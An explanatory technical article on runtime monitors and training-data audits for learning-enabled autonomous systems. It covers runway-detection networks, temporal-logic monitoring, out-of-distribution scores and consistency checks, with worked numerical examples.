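# Runtime monitoring of learning-enabled autonomous systems and auditing of their training data

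## What are runtime monitors and data audits, and why do learned components need both?

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a vehicle, aircraft or robot that acts without continuous human control and contains at least one learned component. A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that observes such a system in operation and accepts or rejects its inputs, outputs or behaviour. A data audit systematically checks whether a data set's coverage, labels, origin and integrity suit its intended use. Engineers use both because neither tests nor proofs can establish in advance that a learned component will behave correctly in every situation.

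Learned components can be used at any stage between sensors and motion. Perception turns camera images or radar echoes into an estimate of what surrounds the vehicle. Prediction forecasts what others nearby will do, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, thrust or braking. Neural networks are hardest to replace in perception. For example, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, see no alternative to them for finding pedestrians in colour camera images.

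A network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image is a convenient example because research on it is public. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public data set of mostly synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a first network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the runway's four corners, and ordinary geometry then computes the aircraft's position and attitude. From several kilometres away, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along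 the direction of flight.

### Why testing and proof fall short

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in transport aircraft. Engineers work toward that target by specifying each part and then showing, through reviews, tests and formal analysis, that the part matches its specification. They can't do this for the runway network because nobody can specify what a runway looks like in pixels.

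Cappi and colleagues try to state conditions on both the aircraft and the image. Conditions on the aircraft are easy to state. For example, it may approach at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. Conditions on the image are harder. Their first attempt covers the infinite set of all images one could see during a landing, which they admit is unusable. They then list the features by which a human recognises a runway, such as a four-sided shape, a clear edge against the surroundings and painted markings. But a stretch of highway also has the shape and the edge, and the markings that would distinguish the two are invisible from far away.

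Testing on held-out images, which developers keep back from training, fills only part of the gap. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, testing can be only one part of verification, because it cannot show the absence of errors. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing from operation alone that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, with 95% confidence, takes about three billion hours without a failure (ln 20 divided by 10⁻⁹). When Valentin and colleagues tested their corner-finding network on 47,472 images, the median error was 1.9 pixels, which is usually good enough, but the mean was 4.4 because of a long tail of images in which something hid the runway or the frame cut it off. Good test scores also do not show whether a network has learned what a runway is or relies on some accidental regularity in the pictures.

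The missing specification also limits formal proof. Researchers have proved robustness guarantees for corner-finding networks, as Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues note in *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a larger successor to the original data set. But no one can state "this network finds the runway" precisely enough for a prover to check. The network's own confidence is little help either, because it can be high when the network is wrong.

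### What a monitor observes, decides and triggers

A monitor checks the component on each input as it is used. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. The right answers that testers have are not available during operation, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists three places to look for them in its guidance on machine learning: the model's input, its output, and the internal representation that connects the two. On the runway network, an input check might compare the image's brightness with that of the training images. An output check might test whether the four corners form a shape that a real runway could have in a camera image, and an internal check might examine the activations of the network's neurons.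 A monitor can also use instruments outside the network, such as satellite positioning, to confirm that the aircraft is on a proper approach.

A monitor usually makes a binary decision to accept or reject, but the grounds for rejection differ. Some monitors reject unfamiliar inputs, and others reject outputs that are probably wrong. The monitors in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) predict whether the component's outputs may lead the whole system to violate a safety requirement. This difference matters in practice because a badly placed bounding box in a single frame, three nautical miles out, is an error but may endanger nobody.

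A fallback is what the system does after an alarm. The landing system might discard the frame and wait for the next, switch to another source of navigation, or hand control to a pilot who breaks off the approach. The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Ferreira and colleagues count the fallback as part of the monitor's design, and object that earlier surveys dealt mostly with detection.

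Monitors are much older than neural networks, but the properties they checked used to be easier to measure. To keep a mobile factory robot from hitting a person, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. A car's emergency brake should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow for a moving vehicle. A simple laser reading does not distinguish the two cases, and a car that stopped for everything would be nearly useless. Distinguishing them from camera pixels takes another learned component, which has the same weaknesses as the one being monitored.

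Monitoring methods come from separate communities. Dependability engineers, who study how systems survive faults, built monitors that enforce safety rules. Formal methods researchers developed runtime verification, which checks a running system's observed behaviour against a formal rule. *Monitizer* (2024) builds on this work and treats monitoring as a less demanding alternative to verifying a whole network. Machine-learning researchers worked on recognising inputs unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that these approaches developed largely in isolation and each cover part of the risk, and they relate the approaches through three regions of the input space.

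### Three regions of the input space

Take the set of all images that the landing camera could deliver, and call it X.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions, such as weather, place and speed, under which engineers designed the system to work. It corresponds to the images in X taken under those conditions. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight without bad weather, a marked and fully visible runway, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits the aircraft's distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), path angles and attitude.

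The in-distribution region contains the images that come from the same distribution as the training data. All other images are out-of-distribution (OOD). The in-distribution region depends on the data set, and its boundary is imprecise because a finite set of images does not determine the distribution they came from.

The model scope belongs to one particular trained network f. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

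D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer for image x. Inputs outside D_f are out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a different network, even one trained for the same task, will probably have a different scope. A perfect monitor would accept every image in D_f and reject every other. Nobody can build one straight from the definition, since a device that computed Ω(x) in flight would make the network unnecessary. (Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in another sense, for images in which the network's internal features lack the runway structure that its output relies on.)

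The regions can disagree in six ways. The images in this table are invented, but a landing system could encounter similar ones.

| In the ODD? | In-distribution? | In the model scope? | Runway image |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | An ordinary approach in sunshine to a typical airport; the box cuts off the far end of the runway |
| yes | no | yes | A desert airport, when the training images show none; the box is right |
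| yes | no | no | Very pale new concrete, absent from training; the network finds nothing |
| no | yes | yes | An approach 5 degrees off the centreline, like many stray training images; the box is right |
| no | yes | no | The same kind of approach; the box lands on a taxiway |
| no | no | yes | Light fog, forbidden by the ODD and absent from training; the box is right |

Dario and colleagues place both the in-distribution region and the model scope inside the ODD. They reason that developers should collect data to represent the ODD, and that inputs from outside it should never reach the network. In practice, both regions can extend beyond the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of the original runway data against the approach cone, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was within the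 ODD, but it still found 4,632 of 8,178 test runways that lay just beyond the limits.

An image can differ from the training distribution in two ways. Covariate shift changes how familiar things look, through haze, a low sun or a noisy sensor. A change of image source alone can cause it. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from four other sources. Semantic shift introduces kinds of things absent from training, such as the large painted cross that marks a closed runway. Authors define these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call a wholly new class of object a "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with odd attributes or in odd situations, like an overturned truck. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a machine-learning survey, uses "out-of-distribution"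 only for inputs that belong to none of the training categories, so a runway in fog would not qualify.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors for learned components compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A monitor can err by rejecting a correct output, which is called a false alarm, or by accepting a wrong one, which is called a miss.

Suppose a monitor scores seven runway images, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. The network is wrong on three of them, which score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and right on four, which score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 gives one miss (the 0.4) and one false alarm (the 0.6). Raising it to 0.65 removes only the false alarm, and lowering it to 0.35 removes only the miss. No threshold removes both, because the wrong output at 0.4 scores below the right output at 0.6.

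AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this overlap without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one wrong and one right output. The wrong output scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. Valentin and colleagues report 0.96 for a monitor that separates image crops containing a runway from crops that leave out all four of its corners, which is easier than spotting a box slightly out of place. A high AUROC also does not determine how many false alarms a crew would face at the threshold in use.

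### What a data audit examines

An audit of the runway data starts from the intended use, meaning the ODD and the task, and compares the data set with it.

Cappi and colleagues adopt definitions that divide coverage into completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the ODD according to specified criteria. It is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter that defines the ODD and matches the distribution specified for each. A data set with a thousand images taken at two miles and one at each of the other distances could be complete without being representative.

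Labels are the recorded correct answers, here the position of the runway in each image. They can be inaccurate or ambiguous. Bougacha and colleagues started with a public database of runway corners whose coordinates were often several metres off, enough to make a label wrong, and had to work out corrected coordinates separately for each source of images. Labels can be ambiguous at airports with parallel runways, which contribute about 64% of the enlarged data set. When two runways appear in one image, it can be impossible to tell from the image alone which one the label refers to. Valentin and colleagues addressed this by adding a small coloured block in the corner of the image to indicate the left, right or centre runway.

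Origin covers where the data came from and whether that source suits the purpose. The generator used for the original runway images could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) to clear daylight. They deferred the harder question of whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

Integrity means that the records are free of corruption and tampering. Some corruption is accidental. For example, while cleaning the enlarged set, Bougacha and colleagues removed images whose camera position was inside a hillside or below ground, and others in which the runway markings had disappeared.

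### Why each safeguard needs the other

Most monitors learn what counts as normal from the same data as the network they check, so faults in that data affect both. In the usual procedure, as Guérin and colleagues describe it, the developer has no examples of unsafe inputs, so the monitor learns the range of safe inputs from the network's training set and rejects anything outside it.

If the training set contains no desert airports, the monitor will tend to raise alarms over deserts. Those alarms are sensible, but they also mean the monitor can repeatedly reject images in conditions the system should handle. Faulty records are worse than missing ones. Leaving in the 4,344 training images from outside the approach cone would make such views look normal to a monitor. A repeated labelling error can teach the network a wrong answer on images that look familiar to the monitor, so the monitor raises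 no alarm.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured part of this effect in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They tested 20 OOD detectors on 396 image classifiers, some trained on clean labels and some on faulty ones. The median AUROC fell by over 5% when about 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This is partly because random label errors make a classifier less confident about everything, so familiar images score more like unfamiliar ones. The images showed everyday subjects rather than runways, but developers attach the same type of detector to perception networks. Conversely, Guérin and colleagues obtained better monitors when they first removed the training images that the network got wrong.

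The threshold can have the same weakness. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) reports that most studies assume operation will closely resemble training when they set the threshold, which is odd because the monitor is meant to detect differences from training.

An audit cannot replace the monitor. It can compare the data only with conditions that somebody listed and recorded. The runway data do not record the weather or lighting for each image, so Dario and colleagues could check only position and attitude. Conditions also change after data collection ends, and the network will make some mistakes even in conditions the data cover well. Sometimes an audit is impossible, because the company that assembles the vehicle often buys the learned component without access to its training data.

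One kind of monitor checks a written rule and does not depend on training data. For example, checking that the aircraft's measured position lies inside the approach cone requires no training images, so gaps in those images do not affect the check. However, such a monitor can catch only what its rule covers.

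## How can a written rule be checked while the system runs?

A monitor needs only the latest position to check that a landing aircraft is inside its approach cone. Many rules also involve order and time. For example, an aircraft should stay in the cone until it touches down, and a car that gets too close to the one ahead should restore the gap within a few seconds. Runtime verification translates such a rule into a program that reads the system's behaviour step by step and reports whether the rule holds.

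### From an execution to a verdict

The program treats an execution as a trace, a sequence of states that each record the relevant facts at one moment. For the landing aircraft, a state might record whether the aircraft is in the cone (c) and whether it is on the ground (d).

Engineers write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about traces. One such logic, linear-time temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means p is true in every state from now on, and "eventually p" means it is true in at least one. "p until q" means q becomes true at some point and p is true in every state before then. The landing rule is therefore "c until d".

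LTL describes infinite traces, because many systems have no planned end, but a monitor has only ever seen a finite beginning. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse a version of the logic made for this situation. Given a finite trace t and a rule φ, the verdict is

- true if every infinite continuation of t satisfies φ,
- false if every infinite continuation of t violates φ,
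- "not yet known" in all other cases.

A verdict of true or false is final. In the rule "c until d", c means the aircraft is inside the cone and d means it has touched down. While the aircraft descends inside the cone, the verdict is "not yet known". It becomes true at touchdown, or false if the aircraft leaves the cone first.

A monitor can compute the verdict by rewriting the rule after each state into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The rule "c until d" stays the same while the aircraft is in the cone and airborne, becomes "true" at touchdown, and becomes "false" if the aircraft leaves the cone while airborne. In a computer-checked proof, Amjad and colleagues showed that this method yields exactly the right verdicts, provided the program recognises every rewritten rule that is certain to be true or certain to be false. Such rules can be hard to recognise. For example, "eventually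 a, or eventually not a" is already certain to be true before the first state arrives, although neither half is certain by itself. Practical tools may use a check that takes less computation but sometimes misses a verdict that is already certain.

Engineers can also do most of the computation before the system starts. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes the standard construction, which builds one automaton for the rule and another for its negation, then merges them into a single finite-state machine. During operation, the monitor only has to move from state to state and read the verdict attached to each one. Three states are enough for the rule "c until d".

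### Rules that no finite trace can settle

For some rules, such as Amjad and colleagues' example "every request is eventually acknowledged", the verdict stays "not yet known" forever. However long the trace, a missing acknowledgement may still arrive, and a later request may still go unanswered. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar rule for a drone, which must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

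A rule is a safety property if every violation shows up within a finite time, as with "the aircraft never exceeds 5 metres per second while taxiing". It is a liveness property if no finite trace can violate it, as with "the aircraft eventually reaches the gate". By a classic theorem, every rule is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". A monitor can report violations of only the safety part. The landing rule, for instance, combines "do not leave the cone before touchdown" with "eventually touch down". An aircraft that hovered in the cone forever would break the rule without triggering an alarm.

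Researchers disagree about which rules to call monitorable. Under the weakest definition, a rule is monitorable if at least one finite trace settles it. Under a stricter one, some continuation must still be able to settle the rule, whatever has happened so far. The rule "the drone is charging in the second state, or it returns to base infinitely often" meets only the weakest definition, because if the drone isn't charging in the second state, nothing that happens later can settle the rule. All safety properties meet the stricter definition.

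The usual way to make a rule with no time limit checkable is to add a deadline. "Every request is acknowledged within two seconds" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect a violation as soon as two seconds pass without an acknowledgement.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) puts deadlines into the operators and replaces true-or-false facts with inequalities on measured quantities. Take the rule "whenever the gap falls below 10 m, it is back to 10 m or more within 2 s". In STL it reads

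always (gap < 10 → eventually within [0, 2] s (gap ≥ 10)).

STL also gives the rule a robustness value, the margin by which it holds or fails. The margin of "gap ≥ 10" is the gap minus 10. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest in its window. "If A then B" is treated as "not A, or B".

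Suppose a car measures gaps of 14, 9, 8 and 11 m at one-second steps and the trace ends there. At each step, the rule's margin is the largest margin from the present through the next two seconds. The last column below lists these values.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap minus 10 (m) | Best margin from now to 2 s later (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

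"Always" takes the smallest value in that column, so the robustness is 1 m. The rule would still hold if every reading were wrong by less than 1 m, which is useful to know when a sensor has a stated error. If the last gap had been 9.5 m, the robustness would have been −0.5 m and the car would have broken the rule.

This result depends on the trace ending there. If the monitor had stopped the calculation at 2 s, it would have found a robustness of −2 m, even though the car still had a second to recover. A running monitor therefore has to wait for the window to close, report "not yet known", or forecast the missing readings. Some monitors that forecast use conformal prediction to bound the error.

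### Monitors on aircraft and drones

Several tools turn such rules into code or circuits for aircraft. In RTLola, engineers write a rule as a set of data streams. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams compute new values from them, and a trigger notifies the operator when a condition is true. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) applied RTLola to the German Aerospace Center's unmanned research helicopters. They compiled the rules onto a configurable chip, with a formal guarantee that the monitor could not interfere with normal flight.

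Four years later, in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024), the group described a longer collaboration with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. They ran their monitors first on log files, then with a simulated aircraft, then on flight hardware. Some were used in test flights of a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. One of these inferred the phase of flight from rotor speeds and other readings, and checked from the ground station that the drone was always in a recognisable phase. The rules changed little during development, but the data formats changed constantly. The group therefore put a conversion layer between the two, so that a new format would not require them to edit the rules and validate them again.

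NASA uses a similar tool, Copilot, on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot translates the rule into C code and can make mistakes in the translation. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that proves, for each monitor, that the C code fires the same triggers as the rule on every possible input. Testing the checker revealed several bugs in Copilot, including one where the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof covers only the translation, so engineers still have to establish that the rule expresses what they meant.

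R2U2, which runs as software or on a configurable chip, produces a stream of time-stamped verdicts. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that engineers have integrated both R2U2 and Copilot into an aircraft. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses R2U2 to monitor a learned component in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from cameras on the wings of a taxiing aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers using these estimates. R2U2 reads the estimates along with other signals, such as wheel speed and image brightness, and can switch from the network to a fallback.

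Some of the rules are simple limits, such as a wheel speed between 0 and 5 metres per second while taxiing. Others allow brief, harmless deviations. For example, a heading estimate may fall outside ±10 degrees for less than two seconds, but no more than three times in 20 seconds.

Another rule, from He and colleagues, shows how easily a formula can fail to express what was intended. The rule is meant to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. The printed formula amounts to "always (error above 10 degrees until, within 9 seconds, error at most 8 degrees)". Taken literally, this is violated as soon as the error is 9 degrees, which is neither above 10 nor at most 8. Proving that the code matches the formula would not reveal this mistake.

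The most elaborate monitor in the study deals with dirt on the camera lens. The researchers placed a black square at different positions in the simulated image and recorded when the aircraft went off course. The square did no harm in many positions, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor therefore weights each obstruction by its position and checks that it persists, so that one harmless speck does not shut the network down. The study reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

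### When the learned component supplies the variables

In the taxiing study, the rules use the network's own estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and heading error. In simulation, the aircraft stayed acceptably close to the centreline only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because the network had trained on bright images without the aircraft's shadow. If the network wrongly but steadily estimated a small error at 3 p.m., a rule limiting that error would still be satisfied while the aircraft drifted towards the edge.

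The main obstacle to checking written rules on systems that rely on learned perception is that perception errors can hide violations. If the network misses the only pedestrian nearby, a rule about "distance to the nearest pedestrian" counts as satisfied because there is no detected pedestrian to apply it to.

The problem does not arise when an independent instrument measures the variables, as radar can for the gap to the car ahead. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, monitored a robot that must keep revisiting every part of a labyrinth. Their rule depends on the robot's position and how uncertain its information about each area has become, so the monitor does not need access to the inner workings of the navigation software. It compares these values with a set of safe states computed in advance. In a small example with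 two areas, one check took 0.03 milliseconds. No comparable instrument exists for pedestrians, and researchers have tried other approaches.

### Rules over learned representations

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid named variables. A pretrained image network, called an encoder, converts each camera frame into a list of numbers, its embedding. Similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. To express "the gripper is empty", the engineer supplies reference images of an empty gripper. The condition holds when the current frame's embedding is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference image's embedding. The temporal operators work as before, and the margin is the threshold minus the distance.

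In one example, the rule is that the gripper always stays empty, and the distance threshold is 0.409. Four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the references. The last distance exceeds the threshold, which gives a robustness of about −0.02, and the robot has in fact grasped the object in that frame.

The threshold comes from recorded runs with known answers. One method picks the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The other uses conformal prediction to favour recall. With the conformal setting used in the experiments, the monitor should detect every true case in at least 90% of new runs, provided those runs resemble the recorded ones.

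In 100 simulated runs of a small car, the threshold with the best F1 score detected 94% of the frames in which the car was near an obstacle. Its precision was 69%, so almost a third of the frames it flagged were false alarms. For the condition "has reached the goal", switching to the conformal threshold raised recall from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%. The same switch lowered recall from 94% to 92% for the obstacle, where misses matter more.

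The method also did fairly well on recordings of real robot arms, with a mean F1 score of 0.81 over five tasks, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model that answered questions about the same frames. Qwen2-VL did slightly better on the longest task, which had four phases (0.59 against 0.53). In simulated tasks with robot arms, the method scored only slightly higher on average than an existing monitor (0.82 against 0.79), and no method did well at sorting blocks.

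These results support rules about recognisable situations, such as whether a robot is holding something. They offer less support for the 10-metre pedestrian rule. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor works only as well as the encoder separates the relevant concepts, and the encoder is itself learned. Similarity between embeddings also doesn't measure distance in metres, so the pedestrian rule would need reference images that capture 10 metres in every kind of street.

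### Inferring the hidden state

Another approach states the rule in terms of actual quantities and treats the perception system's reports as noisy evidence about them. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an aircraft landing on a runway that ground vehicles cross. The rule sets a minimum distance between the aircraft and the vehicles, but the monitor receives only the vehicles' perceived positions.

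The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which specifies the possible true states of the scene, the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step, and the probability of each observation in each state. From the observations so far, the monitor calculates how likely each state is. It then computes the probability that the aircraft will break the rule within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

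The probabilities come from simulated runs that record the true positions. Rare situations yield few samples and so poor estimates, which is why Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose the chance that a waiting vehicle enters the runway in the next step is initially assumed to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and this assumption counts as much as two observations. If the vehicle enters in 2 of 8 recorded cases, the lower bound becomes (2 × 0.1 + 2) / (2 + 8) = 0.22 and the upper bound (2 × 0.9 + 2) / (2 + 8) = 0.38. More data narrow the interval. The monitor reports the highest risk that is possible for any values within the intervals. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, it never reports less risk than a monitor with the exact model would.

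The benchmarks, all simulated, included smaller versions of the landing, a pair of robots and a board game. The interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than a monitor with the exact model at every alarm threshold, except in a version of the board game that hid part of the state from the learner. It also raised a modest number of extra false alarms. Two monitors that learned directly from observations, without a model of the system, were much less accurate. In one of the two-robot benchmarks, a monitor that used single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk on almost half the traces.

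The main weakness is that the approach works poorly on large models. When the landing model had 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and with 21,520 states the learning did not finish in 12 hours. The guarantee that the intervals converge on the true probabilities also assumes that the developers listed the right states. If they left out fog, for example, the model cannot account for its effect on the cameras.

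### Consistency rules on outputs

An engineer may know that certain outputs can't all be right without knowing which output is correct. For example, a car does not vanish for a tenth of a second and then return, so a network that reports this has made a mistake. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) express such knowledge as short programs called model assertions, which read a network's recent inputs and outputs and return a score when something looks wrong.

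The "flicker" assertion fires when a detected object disappears and soon comes back, and "appear" fires when an object shows up too briefly. A third fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. The last projects the objects that one network found with lidar, a laser scanner, onto the camera image and checks whether the camera's network found them too. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

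The researchers inspected 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The network was wrong in 96% of the cases for "flicker", 88% for "appear", 100% for the overlapping boxes and 98% for the sensor comparison. The network was very confident in some of these errors, up to the 94th percentile of all its detections, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them.

The same rules can suggest corrections. When a car's box briefly disappears, its boxes in the neighbouring frames indicate where the missing one belongs. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 frames of street video, 750 of which had triggered "flicker", using such corrections instead of human labels. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

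Inspecting alarms shows how often they are right, but not how many errors raised no alarm. "Flicker" can fire only once the object has reappeared, after the vehicle has already driven for a moment as if nothing were there. It also needs closely spaced frames, so the researchers did not use it on the study's driving data, which had only two frames per second. At least in the printed sample code, the sensor comparison counts lidar detections without a camera match but not the reverse, so an object that only the camera detects raises no alarm. If both networks miss a pedestrian in every frame, their outputs are consistent and none of these assertions fires.

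## How does a monitor score an input as unlike the training data?

A monitor can also work without a written rule, by scoring how far a camera frame is from the training data. These out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors differ mainly in whether they compute the score from the network's output, its internal activations, the raw input, or the outputs of several networks.

Developers usually set the threshold on familiar images held back from training, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. Studies then report what share of foreign images it accepts as well. This miss rate at 5% false alarms often appears under the name FPR95. On a camera that delivers ten frames a second, 5% would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. A vehicle would need far fewer, at the price of more misses. (Conformal prediction can set the threshold for any of these scores.)

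### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes of covariate shift. Parts can fail, as when a camera blurs, its mounting vibrates, or one software module uses Celsius and another Fahrenheit. Rain or fog can be heavier than the designers anticipated. Developers may have collected too little data on situations that are dangerous or expensive to record. Owners may also use a system somewhere it wasn't designed for, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

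Semantic shift can arise because a kind of object was too rare to appear in the training data, or because the system's job changes. For example, a hospital robot that switches from cleaning to delivering medicines will encounter different objects in the same building.

These shifts also differ in speed. The lights in a warehouse can fail instantly, while the crops around a farm robot change over weeks. A score for a single frame can catch the lighting failure, but slow change may show up only when engineers compare batches of recent inputs with the training set. Hodge and colleagues add that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. They therefore recommend monitoring several things at once.

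### Scores from the network's output

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and later studies still use it for comparison. Unfamiliar images tend to get a lower maximum than familiar ones, but their probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes because the exponentials magnify small differences between the class scores.

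The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a replacement, uses the same logits:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T),

where the constant T is usually 1. High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The sign is easy to get wrong: *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints this formula but gives the direction the wrong way round. A monitor built that way would accept the strangest inputs and reject the most ordinary.

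Suppose a classifier distinguishes cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and receives two images.

| Image | Logits (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 0 | 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94 | −ln 58.3 = −4.1 |
| B | 2, 10, 9 | 22,026 / 30,137 = 0.73 | −ln 30,137 = −10.3 |

Image B is more suspicious under the softmax score, while image A is more suspicious under the energy score. B might show a person pushing a bicycle, with strong evidence for two classes at once. A has little evidence for any class, but "car" is well ahead of the other two.

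The scores disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 6 to each of A's logits would leave its probability at 0.94 and lower its energy to −10.1. Liu and colleagues report that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number nearly equal maximum probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

Averaged over six foreign data sets, energy cut that classifier's miss rate from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets. Liu and colleagues argue that energy should work because training pushes down the energy of the training images. Experiments show that familiar images tend to have low energy, but the standard training loss does not guarantee it. That loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits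 changes its energy without changing the loss.

### Scores from internal features

The layer before the logits turns each image into a list of numbers called features, perhaps 512 of them in a small network. Feature-based detectors rely on the assumption that images like the training data occupy a limited region of feature space, and they differ in how they represent that region.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a cloud with its own mean μ_c, and assume that all the clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input with features f(x) is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

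d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while an input 2 units from the mean along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because values that far from the mean are rarer for the second feature.

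With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance alone caught 55% of house-number images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 32% for softmax. The rate rose to 96% when Lee and colleagues slightly altered each input before scoring it and combined scores from several layers. Both additions have settings that need tuning. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) list this study among those that tuned such settings on test images, which makes results look too good. Using separate images for tuning, they measured an AUROC of only 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones.

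The clouds may also have the wrong shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class statistically and found that they did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes. Their own detector makes no such assumption:

1. Rescale the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and store it.
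2. Do the same with the features of the new input.
3. Measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest stored neighbour.
4. Raise an alarm if that distance exceeds the threshold.

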